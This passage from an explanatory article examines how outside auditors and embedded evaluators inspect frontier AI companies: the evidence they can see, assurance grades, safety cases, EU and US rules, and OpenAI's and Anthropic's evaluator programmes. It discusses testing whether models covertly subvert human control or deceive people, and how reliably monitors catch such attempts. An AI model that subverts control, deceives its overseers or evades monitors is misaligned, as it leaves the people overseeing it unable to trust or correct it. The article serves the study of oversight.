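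Auditors can also work at the company's offices on its machines. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Contracts can bind AI auditors to secrecy, as they do financial auditors. US law also restricts conflicts of interest in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because companies regularly try to recruit their rivals' researchers.

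Secrecy is harder to manage when the sensitive information is also the evidence. A description of how a company trained a model may explain why the model deceives people, but it may also help a competitor. An auditor can read the description under a confidentiality agreement, but readers of the published report then have to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

### Grading audits and arguing for safety

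Anyone relying on an audit's conclusion needs to know how thorough the audit was. Accountants have long distinguished between a full audit of a company's accounts, which gives "reasonable" assurance, and a shorter review, which gives only "limited" assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels for the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, have deep and timely access, and keep checking as risks changed. The paper also considers alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

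Grades would prevent a brief test from passing for a full inspection. One team might query a model for two days, while another might spend four months with access to the weights, training records and staff. Both could truthfully report that they found no deception, but the second audit would be far better evidence. But a grade can't make up for poor tools. In the auditing experiments, greater access hardly helped with the hardest models.

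A safety case requires the developer to explain why a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a company might need one before it trains or fine-tunes a model.

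The developer divides a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify such claims. Apollo has since agreed to assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models subvert human control:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
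- People would be able to detect reasoning that leads to it.

Setting the claims out like this helps show how one depends on another. A company might report that it has never detected an attempt at subversion. If its monitors catch half of all attempts, and each attempt is equally likely to escape, the chance of missing ten in a row is about 1 in 1,000. If they catch only a tenth, the chance is 35 per cent, and a clean record is weak evidence that there were no attempts. An auditor should therefore test the monitors before relying on the record.

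This is close to what Newman wanted from modellers, and writing the argument down would also help with Saltelli's "assumption hunting". But the developer usually wants to proceed, and may leave out a danger that nobody at the company has thought of. A safety case requires someone to look inside the model only if one of its claims concerns the internals or a regulator insists on evidence about them.

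### What governments and companies have agreed

The European Union has the clearest power to look inside a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, either when documents are not enough to show that a company complies with the act or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

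The Commission can therefore examine a model's behaviour and a company's process, and it can ask to see internals, but it does not have to inspect any model. Source code is less informative for a neural network than for CovidSim, because the network stores what it has learned in its weights. The Commission would have to rely on the broader wording about technical means to see those weights.

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit is well suited to checking process, since an auditor can compare a company's records with its commitments without examining the model's internals. How much auditors learn about those internals will depend on the access they get. California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors, but a register doesn't require anyone to inspect behaviour, process or internals.

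Companies also publish their own accounts of compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a framework that explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. An auditor can use it to learn what the company has promised, but someone still has to check that it keeps those promises.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to NPR, they agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. These commitments cover behaviour and process, but do not require companies to let outsiders examine their models' weights. A company that breaks them faces no legal penalty.

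### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more. Anthropic said it would embed outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. That access would cover process and behaviour, and could extend to the models' internals.

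Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading it. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that depends on a company for other income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August investigation, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had still affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

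What evaluators could publish soon came into dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

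OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Kind of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Behaviour and process |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Internals |
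| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Behaviour and process |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Process |

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company can have much wider access than queries allow, including source code, training data, monitoring records and versions of a model saved during training, depending on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review on site.

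This access is still narrower than an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She said employees help outsiders notice what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

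Access to staff also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's published terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but don't let it request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.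 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Apollo plans to publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. If its team started when OpenAI announced the programme, its four months of work will end in March 2027.
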